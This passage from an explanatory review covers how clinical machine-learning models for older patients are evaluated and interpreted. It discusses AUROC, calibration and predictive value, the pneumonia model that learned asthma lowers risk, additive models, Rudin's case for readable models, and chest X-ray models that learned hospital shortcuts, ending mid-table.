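# Interpretability and trust in machine learning for diagnosis and the nursing care of older people

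## What a test score measures and what an explanation claims

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of from written rules. In medicine, the examples are past patients. Developers collect the records of thousands of people and pair what clinicians knew about each of them at the time (such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values, an X-ray, or the text of a nurse's note) with a recorded outcome, such as a diagnosis or a death. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output comes close to the recorded outcomes. The finished model takes a new patient's data and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or that something will happen later, such as a fall, a return to hospital, or death within a month.

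Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for covid-19, and add that very few come into routine use. Older people often encounter the models that are used, as hospital patients and care home residents. They are also difficult for the models to assess. Many have several illnesses at once, so one symptom can have several causes, and the training data may include few of the oldest people.

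Many recent models, including the deep neural networks used in chatbots and most image recognition, pass their inputs through millions or billions of fitted numbers. That is too many for anyone to read and see why one patient's risk came out at 34%. A clinician deciding whether to act on the 34% usually has only a score from testing the model on other patients and, if the developer supplies one, an explanation of the output.

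### What a good score is evidence for

Developers should not score a model on the same patients whose data trained it. A model with many adjustable numbers can overfit, which means it fits chance patterns that hold only for those patients. Collins and colleagues demonstrate the size of the effect with the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of them pure noise, and scored each model on the patients used to build it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model built on all the patients scored 0.815.

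The common remedy is to keep some patients, called the test set, out of training and score the finished model on them. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that reuse the whole dataset for the same purpose, because splitting it wastes information. A good score on the test set is evidence that, on average, the model's output agreed with the recorded outcome for patients from the same source as the training patients, under the care those patients were getting at the time.

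A model's average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group of patients. Suppose that 2% of the test patients are over 90, and that a model classifies 90% of everyone else correctly but only half of the over-90s. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, only 0.8 points lower than its accuracy for the younger patients. Nobody would notice that difference, yet on a geriatric ward the model would do no better than a coin toss for patients over 90. The only protection is to compute the score separately for that group, which requires enough test patients over 90.

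### The measures

"Test score" can refer to several different numbers. The main one reported is usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the c statistic. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

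The AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91. If every risk were divided by 100, a woman with near-certain cancer would get a risk below 1%, but the AUROC would still be 0.91 because the order would not change.

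The division destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated, since the women had 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case with larger consequences. Two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had nearly the same AUROC in two million patients (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUROC, would select 206. Machine learning papers nevertheless leave out calibration more often than any other measure, according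 to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery.

To act on a predicted probability, a ward needs a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. Three more measures depend on that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours (a sensitivity of 95%) and did not flag 296 of the 460 benign ones (a specificity of 64%). Of its 578 alarms, 414 were correct (a positive predictive value of 72%).

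Sensitivity and specificity start from the true diagnosis, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. A nurse who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that depends heavily on how common the disease is among the patients on whom the model runs. If *p* is the share of patients who have the disease, then

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

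Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 1,000 patients in two places.

| Per 1,000 patients | 30% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 270 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 700 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 70 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 270 of 340, about 79% | 18 of 116, about 16% |

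The model is the same in both columns. In the second place five alarms in six are false, simply because there are so many healthy patients to be wrong about. ADNEX would fare no better. Nearly half of the women in its test had cancer; with the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5% do, about 12% of its alarms would be correct. (In practice sensitivity and specificity would probably shift as well, since the patients would differ in other ways.)

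Whether 16% is good enough depends on what follows the alarm, because a needless operation does much more harm than a needless blood test. Van Calster and colleagues account for this with a measure called net benefit, which weights false alarms by the harm they do and subtracts them from the correct alarms. A threshold of 10% for ADNEX means that surgeons accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer operated on properly. Compared with advanced surgery for all 894 women, using the model spares 296 of them a needless advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, avoiding 296 needless operations is worth as much as operating properly on about 33 cancers, so the model's net gain is equivalent to about 13 cancers. This gain is smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might lead a reader to expect, and it can't be worked out from the AUROC alone. Van Calster and colleagues conclude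 that good discrimination and calibration cannot by themselves justify using a model in practice.

### Four gaps between the score and the patient

All of these measures compare the model's output with a label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The label may not be what clinicians want to know. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to predict who would need care and used future healthcare costs as the label. Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, in large part because they had less access to care, so the algorithm passed over many who were seriously ill. The algorithm may have predicted costs well, and a test set would not have exposed the fault, because it would also have used costs as the label.

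A model's test score may also not hold in a new setting. A random split of one hospital's records gives two groups of patients who shared the same scanners, admission rules and billing codes. Researchers often describe the test group as independent, which Collins and colleagues call a misnomer. External validation is stricter, because researchers test the model on patients from a hospital, country or period that did not supply its training data. Calibration in particular tends to be worse in the new setting. A model from a university hospital, which sees more of the disease, will overestimate risk in a district hospital that sees less. A model that passes one external test may still fail at the next hospital. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make this point in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Many models are never externally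 validated at all. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, an October 2026 review, covers seven models for the outcome of peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining, in people on dialysis. One of the seven had an external validation, and none had a prospective one.

The data also reflect the treatment that patients received, which is harder to see. A model trained on past patients predicts what happens to people under the care of that time. If doctors treated one group more intensively and its members survived, the model rates the group as low-risk, as a well-known pneumonia model did with asthma patients. The problem gets worse when clinicians act on the predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) construct an example from end-stage cancer in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital has given palliative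 radiotherapy to everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped.

In an invented example, half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and under radiotherapy 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group live for six months. The AUROC is then about 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group falls to 30%, which widens the gap between the groups and raises the AUROC to 0.70. The model appears to have improved, although twenty more of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Conversely, the score drops when doctors treat high-risk patients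 and save them, because the predicted deaths do not happen. The proofs of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple situation, with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that previously went to everyone or to no one. They also show that, in this situation, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because patients at each level of risk fare exactly as they did before.

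A hospital's ordinary records don't reveal such an error either. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a heart-lung machine to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Over the years the machines improve enough that these patients would survive on one, but nobody learns this because none of them gets one.

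Finally, a test score measures the model alone, not how clinicians use it. A nurse who has heard many false alarms may ignore a correct one, or a doctor may follow a wrong suggestion against better judgment, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Abdelqader and colleagues cite mammography experiments in which wrong suggestions from an AI system swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. They argue that the right comparison is often between clinicians with the model and clinicians without it. Comparing the model with a clinician working alone doesn't show how clinicians perform when they use it.

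### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

People want explanations largely because of these gaps. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) surveyed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found that people ask for interpretability when a model can perform well on a test set but still do badly in actual use. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need arises from incompleteness, when developers have not managed to specify the whole problem. Their medical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the pills. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, such as that caused by a small sample, which statisticians can quantify. Error bars do not account for a consideration that was left out of the problem. They also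 note that some systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation because mistakes have no serious consequences or long use has shown that the system works.

People use the word "interpretability" for two different things, and Lipton's paper is the usual reference for the distinction. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read. Examples are a score that adds up a few points for age, pulse and breathing rate, and a short sum of curves, each of which gives the risk for one measurement. A post hoc explanation is an account of the model's output that a second method produces after training, while the model itself stays as unreadable as before. It can be a heatmap over an X-ray (a saliency map), a list of each feature's contribution to the prediction (SHAP values are the best-known kind), a set of similar past patients, or a paragraph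 of text. Post hoc explanations appeal to developers because they can keep a large, accurate model and add the explanation later.

Readability is a matter of degree. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to understand than a small neural network, and that even a short model can mislead a careless reader. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Frail old people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill, so if the model omits age, a reader who can see the whole calculation may still wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

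Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish global from local explanations. A global explanation describes patterns in the whole model, such as how predicted risk changes with age across all patients. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model predicted a high risk of falling for an 84-year-old woman. A short, readable model provides both. Most post hoc methods in clinical use are local, and an explanation for one patient may not hold for the next. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel of an image may produce a very different saliency map.

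A post hoc explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computed. It is plausible if it fits what the reader already believes about the disease. Suppose a model flags pneumonia because of a marker in the corner of the X-ray. A heatmap that highlights the corner looks absurd, but it is faithful and would save the hospital from a bad model. Clinicians who judge explanations by how sensible they look will instead prefer a false heatmap that highlights the lower left lung. Lipton warned that methods that developers tune to please their users may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", and he compared them to admissions officers who cite "leadership" when the real ground is race.

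Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a post hoc explanation cannot be wholly faithful. If a simple second model, built to explain the original, matched it in every respect, the original would already be readable and need no explanation. If the second model does not match, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. This seems right about explanations meant to stand in for the entire model, but it is less damaging to more modest claims. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the statement "Without the raised creatinine the risk would have been 12%" by changing the creatinine value and running the model again.

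Researchers still do not agree on the vocabulary a decade after Lipton wrote. Afroogh and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that developers and domain experts can understand directly, and they put "explanation" in quotation marks when it refers to post hoc methods. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of September 2026, uses "interpretability" for the clarity of a model's inner functioning and "explainability" for methods that give explanations physicians can understand. Both keep Lipton's division. But a method could meet the review's definition of explainability by giving an explanation that physicians understand but that is untrue of the model.

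### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Developers want explanations so they can find faults. They have hours or days, can read code, and are looking for patterns across many patients, so a global explanation suits them even if it is messy. An implausible result is useful to them because it may point to an error they can still correct.

A clinician at the bedside has perhaps a minute to decide whether to follow the model's prediction for one patient. A local explanation helps if it lets the clinician tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, but does harm if it only makes every prediction more convincing. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may rest on familiarity, from reliance, a practical dependence that consistent performance justifies. An explanation can increase trust without giving the clinician better grounds for reliance.

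A patient, or a daughter acting for her father, may want to contest a refused treatment or a cut in the hours of nursing care. For this purpose, Lipton requires that the explanation consist of statements someone could show to be false, and that there be a way to change the decision if they are. "The algorithm considered your overall profile" fails both conditions. "You can climb stairs unaided" meets the first, but it meets the second only if someone with the power to restore the hours will listen.

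Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers pursue these incompatible aims under one name, so that a method built for debugging is shown to a physician as a reason for trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose matching the test to the claim, and they describe three kinds of test. The least expensive involves no people and scores the explanation on a formal property, such as the number of features in it. In the second, lay volunteers do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation. The most expensive measures whether the explanation helps the professionals who will use it do their actual work better. For a diagnostic model this means doctors making diagnoses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped the doctors.

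## A pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide where to treat people with pneumonia. Its models had to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because a hospital stay has its own dangers.

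The most accurate model was a neural net. On one dataset it reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's researchers nevertheless judged the net too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

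The reason was a rule that another program had learned from the same kind of data: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This program made its predictions with if-then rules, which made it less accurate than the net but easy to read. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and hospitals admit them at once, often straight to intensive care, and that this care worked so well that fewer of them died. The explanation is convincing, but neither account describes a test of it.

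The team was sure that the neural net had learned the same pattern. A hospital that followed the net might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. The team could have repaired this fault, for example by retraining the net without the asthma feature, but decided against using the net because nobody could tell which other faults it contained. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, the net might have rated them as low-risk too. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the team could see the negative weight in that model and change it.

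### Why no test set could reveal the fault

An invented test set has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have asthma. The death rate for patients with asthma is 5% under intensive care and would be 25% at home. The death rate for everyone else is 10%. The test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma also had intensive care, and 10 of the 200 died.

A model that gives asthmatics a risk of 5% and everyone else 10% is perfectly calibrated on these patients. Its AUROC is 0.55, which is low only because asthma is its single feature. A second model gives asthmatics a risk of 25%, which is their risk if they are sent home and therefore the figure a doctor needs when making that decision. On the test set, this model predicts 50 deaths among the asthmatics, but only 10 occurred, and its AUROC is 0.45, worse than guessing. Developers who went by the scores would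 choose the first model. If the hospital then sent the 200 asthmatics home as low-risk patients, 40 more of them would die.

The records contain few or no asthmatics who stayed at home, so the death rate for such patients is missing. More test patients would not supply it, and neither would external validation at another hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care. Researchers usually can't collect the figure either, since they would have to withhold care from people who need it.

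The 5% is still the right figure for an insurance company deciding how much money to set aside. Caruana points out that the insurer wants to know how many customers will die under the care they will actually get, so a model that rates asthmatics as low-risk is more accurate for this purpose than one that doesn't. The model is wrong when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. The data and the test score are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them whether the model suits its purpose.

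### A model made of curves

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets with a generalized additive model. This is a model that adds up one curve per feature. They also let it include some terms for pairs of features:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of death, and the logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. The constant β₀ is the baseline, *x*ⱼ is the patient's value for feature *j* (such as age), and *f*ⱼ is the curve that turns that value into points. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but an additive model lets the curves bend. This matters for measurements such as body temperature, where very low and very high values are both dangerous.

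The pair terms *f*ᵢⱼ capture combined effects of two features that separate curves cannot. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest adults and less for older patients. A reader can view a pair term as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis.

To calculate a patient's risk, one adds the points from each graph to the baseline and converts the sum *s* to a probability with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). The table shows this calculation for two patients, using the values that Caruana and colleagues give for the baseline, age and a fever above 41.5 °C, and assuming that all the other terms add up to zero.

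| | Age 40 | Age 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Points for age | −0.27 | +0.35 |
| Risk without fever | 8% | 14% |
| Points for fever | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Risk with fever | 19% | 30% |

The fever adds one point for both patients, which multiplies each patient's odds of death by about 2.7. It raises the older patient's risk by more percentage points because that patient's risk was higher to begin with.

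Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses a single feature and corrects part of the error left by the earlier trees. The trees for age, for example, add up to the age curve. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which also showed how much each curve varied between resamples. Then they held the curves fixed, ranked all 1,035 pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each pair could explain, and added the best ten.

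The developers shift every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets anyone delete a graph without raising or lowering the predictions overall. An expert who distrusts the asthma graph can set it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma adds points. The graphs are "an exact description" of how the model computes its prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) puts it.

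The dataset held 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 features for each patient. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The additive model reached an AUROC of 0.857 with pairs and 0.854 without them. Random forests, which average the votes of many large decision trees and are much harder to read, reached 0.846, and logistic regression reached 0.843. Part of the additive model's gain came from fitting curves that could follow the data. In the 1990s, doctors had cut each measurement into bands for the logistic regression, with one band for everybody aged 89 or over, and the additive model's AUROC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same bands.

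This is a good result for a readable model, but on this dataset the neural net had led logistic regression by only about 0.02. The net's large lead, 0.86 to 0.77, was on the project's other dataset, so the 2015 experiment doesn't show that an additive model would have closed the larger gap.

### Reading the curves

The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but this time the fault was visible in the second graph. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients too got more care and got it sooner. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s because the rule-writing program had produced no rules about chest pain. Removing only the asthma fault from the neural net would have left these other effects in place.

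Some graphs revealed faults in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of the patients, apparently because hospital staff entered a zero when they considered the rate normal.

The age curve deserves a closer look, since most of the patients were between 60 and 90. Predicted risk is low and flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs fast. Age begins to add to the risk at about 70, contributes 0.20 points at 82 and 0.35 at 86, and adds little more after that. There are three oddities:

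- At 67 the curve jumps. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a cause, because it may change people's activity, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The estimates in this range varied little between resamples, so the jump may be real.
- At 86 it jumps again. Doctors may treat people over 85 differently, consciously or not, or the jump may be an accident of the method, since the estimates vary more at this age.
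- Above 100 the curve falls. Few patients were older than 95, and the estimates are compatible with a flat line, so the fall is probably the result of overfitting.

If the second jump does come from less intensive treatment, the curve shows the effect of poorer care as a risk of age, much as the model showed the effect of better care as a benefit of asthma. The error about age is harder to catch because readers expect risk to rise as people get older. A doctor would question a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia, but few would question a curve on which people of 86 die more often than people of 84.

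Treatment also affects the patterns that models learn from other hospital data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models on intensive care records and found that the risk of death rose with blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They think that doctors step up treatment at these thresholds, so patients just above one do better than those just below it. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises readers to be suspicious of any jump at a round number, because human habits or policies almost always cause it.

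### Harm that leaves the score intact

In the invented asthma example, once the asthmatics are at home and die at a rate of 25%, the model's AUROC drops from 0.55 to 0.39, so a hospital that monitors the score would at least notice afterwards. But in the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the score went up after a hospital withdrew treatment from the patients who benefited most from it. They work out when the score falls and when it rises.

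In the simple situation that their proofs cover, the new policy treats only one of two groups, where previously both or neither had the treatment. The treatment therefore changes for only one group, and if the mix of patients stays the same, any change in the AUROC must come from that group. The score rises if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens and falls if the gap narrows. Whether a wider gap is good news depends on which group moved:

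| Patients treated under the new policy | Treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor predicted outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a poor predicted outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Patients with a good prognosis are treated as before, so the AUROC can rise only if those with a poor prognosis now do worse. If the treatment harms nobody, a policy of this kind never lowers the AUROC, whether or not the model was accurate to begin with. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 in some cases. In the last row, a hospital could make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is saving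 patients because its AUROC fell.

Real hospitals do not fit these assumptions exactly, because treatment before the model was seldom all or nothing and models have many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. But doctors do withhold treatment after a prediction of a poor outcome. They use the Manchester score, which predicts survival in small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines predictions about patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the death appears to confirm the prediction. A model that uses do-not-resuscitate orders to predict deaths carries a similar risk.

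One proposed remedy is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests this for models that judge whether treatment is pointless, and acknowledges that it would leave the models less to learn from. The remedy also requires a record of which decisions influenced which outcomes. In the pneumonia data, treatment had influenced the outcome of practically every patient.

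Reading the model would not have protected the radiotherapy patients. The model has a single feature and is easy to understand. It predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, which is true and is what oncologists expect, but it contains nothing about how well each group responds to radiation. People could notice the asthma rule because it was surprising, whereas this model looks sensible and still does harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend building models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, which is closer to what a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know.

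### Rudin's case for readable models

Caruana and colleagues started from the common view that developers often have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a "myth" that this trade-off is necessary, at least for structured data (tables of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure). Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models for important decisions and stop adding explanations to unreadable ones.

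The empirical part of the argument is that different methods usually score about the same on structured data, and that developers can see what is wrong with their data when the model is readable. In Rudin's example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data after reading the results improved it significantly. Most papers measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset, which leaves out the gain from correcting the data.

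Rudin's theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. This set is often large because there is too little patient data to determine which of many different models is right. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This makes it plausible, but doesn't guarantee, that a readable and accurate model exists for a given problem, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

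Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin argues that an explanation of an unreadable model cannot be wholly faithful. She adds that if the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a user can't know whether the present case is among the other 10%. In practice, doctors also often have information that the model lacks, such as that a patient lives alone. With a readable model they can see that this is missing and adjust for it, but with an unreadable one they can't tell whether the model already accounts for it through some other feature.

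Rudin proposes that for certain important decisions, the law should forbid an unreadable model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported score but would struggle to prove that no readable alternative exists. Rudin expects companies to resist, since they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but can hardly charge for a short list of rules that anyone can copy.

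Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on structured data. Chang and colleagues compared additive models with more complex methods on ten datasets, six of them medical. The best additive models without pair terms had an average AUROC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees that can combine several features. There were exceptions, such as one set of intensive care records on which random forests reached 0.860 and the tree-based additive model 0.834. A hospital would have to decide whether that difference justifies giving up the graphs. These results don't carry over to X-rays or free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images and describes networks that classify a picture by its resemblance to parts of known examples, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks.

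### The limits of reading

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and it nearly matched boosted trees (0.7833 against 0.7835). But it had 4,456 terms. For a single patient, the developers could sort the terms by their contribution and show the top few. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 in the past year. Such local explanations are useful, but checking the whole model for faults like the asthma term would mean looking through thousands of graphs. Reviewers who start with the terms that matter most to the overall score will reach the ones that affect only a small group last.

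A shorter model, with fewer features, is easier to check but may be less accurate for small groups. Chang and colleagues compared two tree-based additive models on census data, one that spread its predictions over many features and one that relied on the strongest few. The second model's prediction error was 5% higher overall, but 19% higher for a group of 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". The study didn't look at the very old, but a feature that matters only for people over 95 could be left out of a short model in the same way.

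Rudin's argument relies on a large set of good models, which creates a second difficulty. If many models fit the data equally well, the curve that a doctor reads is only one of several that the developers could have drawn. It accurately shows how its own model works, but it may not accurately show the disease. On the pneumonia data, Chang and colleagues found that an additive model made of smooth curves reached an AUROC of 0.852 and one made of small trees reached 0.853. Trees easily produce sudden jumps, which smooth curves cannot show. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a false jump at 225. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues had thought that the fine detail in their tree-based curves was probably genuine, partly because their smooth model predicted less well. Since Chang and colleagues found almost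 no difference between the two kinds of model, the jumps at ages 67 and 86 are weaker evidence about old people than they first appeared.

Finally, experts can repair a model wrongly. Suppose the asthma term in the invented example subtracts 0.75 from the log-odds, which lowers a risk of 10% to 5%. If an expert deletes the term, the model gives asthmatics a risk of 10%, still less than half of what they would face at home. The correct term would add 1.1 to the log-odds, but that number comes from the 25% death rate assumed in the example. In practice the expert would have to guess the value, and the test set could not confirm the guess, because any move towards the correct value makes the model's score worse.

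Removing the asthma feature before training is no safer, because the model could still learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to see. Caruana therefore advises developers to keep suspicious features in during training and edit their graphs afterwards.

The edit may still remove a real pattern. In the 2022 slides, Caruana corrects the fall in risk above age 100 by forcing the curve never to go down. That is probably right, given how few patients were that old. But a footnote in the 2015 paper raises the possibility that people who live past 100 belong to a rare group with genes that help them survive. If so, the corrected model overstates their risk, and the data include too few of them for anyone to notice.

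## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Doctors could check the additive pneumonia model graph by graph because each of its features, such as age or asthma, is meaningful by itself. A chest X-ray enters a model as a grid of brightness values, often 224 by 224, that have no meaning individually. Most models that classify X-rays are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image and combine the results through many layers. One widely used network, DenseNet-121, has about seven million adjustable numbers, so people have to rely on test scores and heatmaps to check it.

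### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one DenseNet-121 model on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each model on new patients from the hospitals it was trained on and on patients from elsewhere, using the Indiana images only for testing.

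| Training hospitals | AUROC inside | AUROC outside |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

All five outside scores are lower than the inside scores, and three of the five differences are too large to be chance. The other two involve the single-hospital models' scores on the Indiana X-rays. Only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so each Indiana score could be off by 0.07 or 0.08 in either direction.

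The model trained on data from both hospitals had by far the highest AUC, but that figure, 0.931, is misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on each hospital's patients separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the models trained at one hospital. The pooled figure was higher because it included comparisons between sick patients at one hospital and healthy patients at the other.

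In Indiana, at a threshold that detected 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases, the model also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia. Only just over 1% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, 63 on average against 47 at the NIH. Part of the gap came from the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images, because it counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

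Zech and colleagues calculated how well the hospital alone could predict pneumonia in the pooled patients. Of all the X-rays with pneumonia in the two collections, 91% came from Mount Sinai, and of those without it, 80% came from the NIH. When a model uses only one yes-or-no feature, its AUROC is the average of these two shares, here about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test patients, which is higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

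If the hospital predicts the label this well, a network can reduce its training error by detecting the hospital, and a difference between two scanners may be easier to detect than a faint shadow in a lung. The scanner difference is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to the patient's disease.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set. The third column below gives the AUROC, calculated from these rates, of a model that uses the hospital alone.

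| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Hospital alone | Network, inside | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
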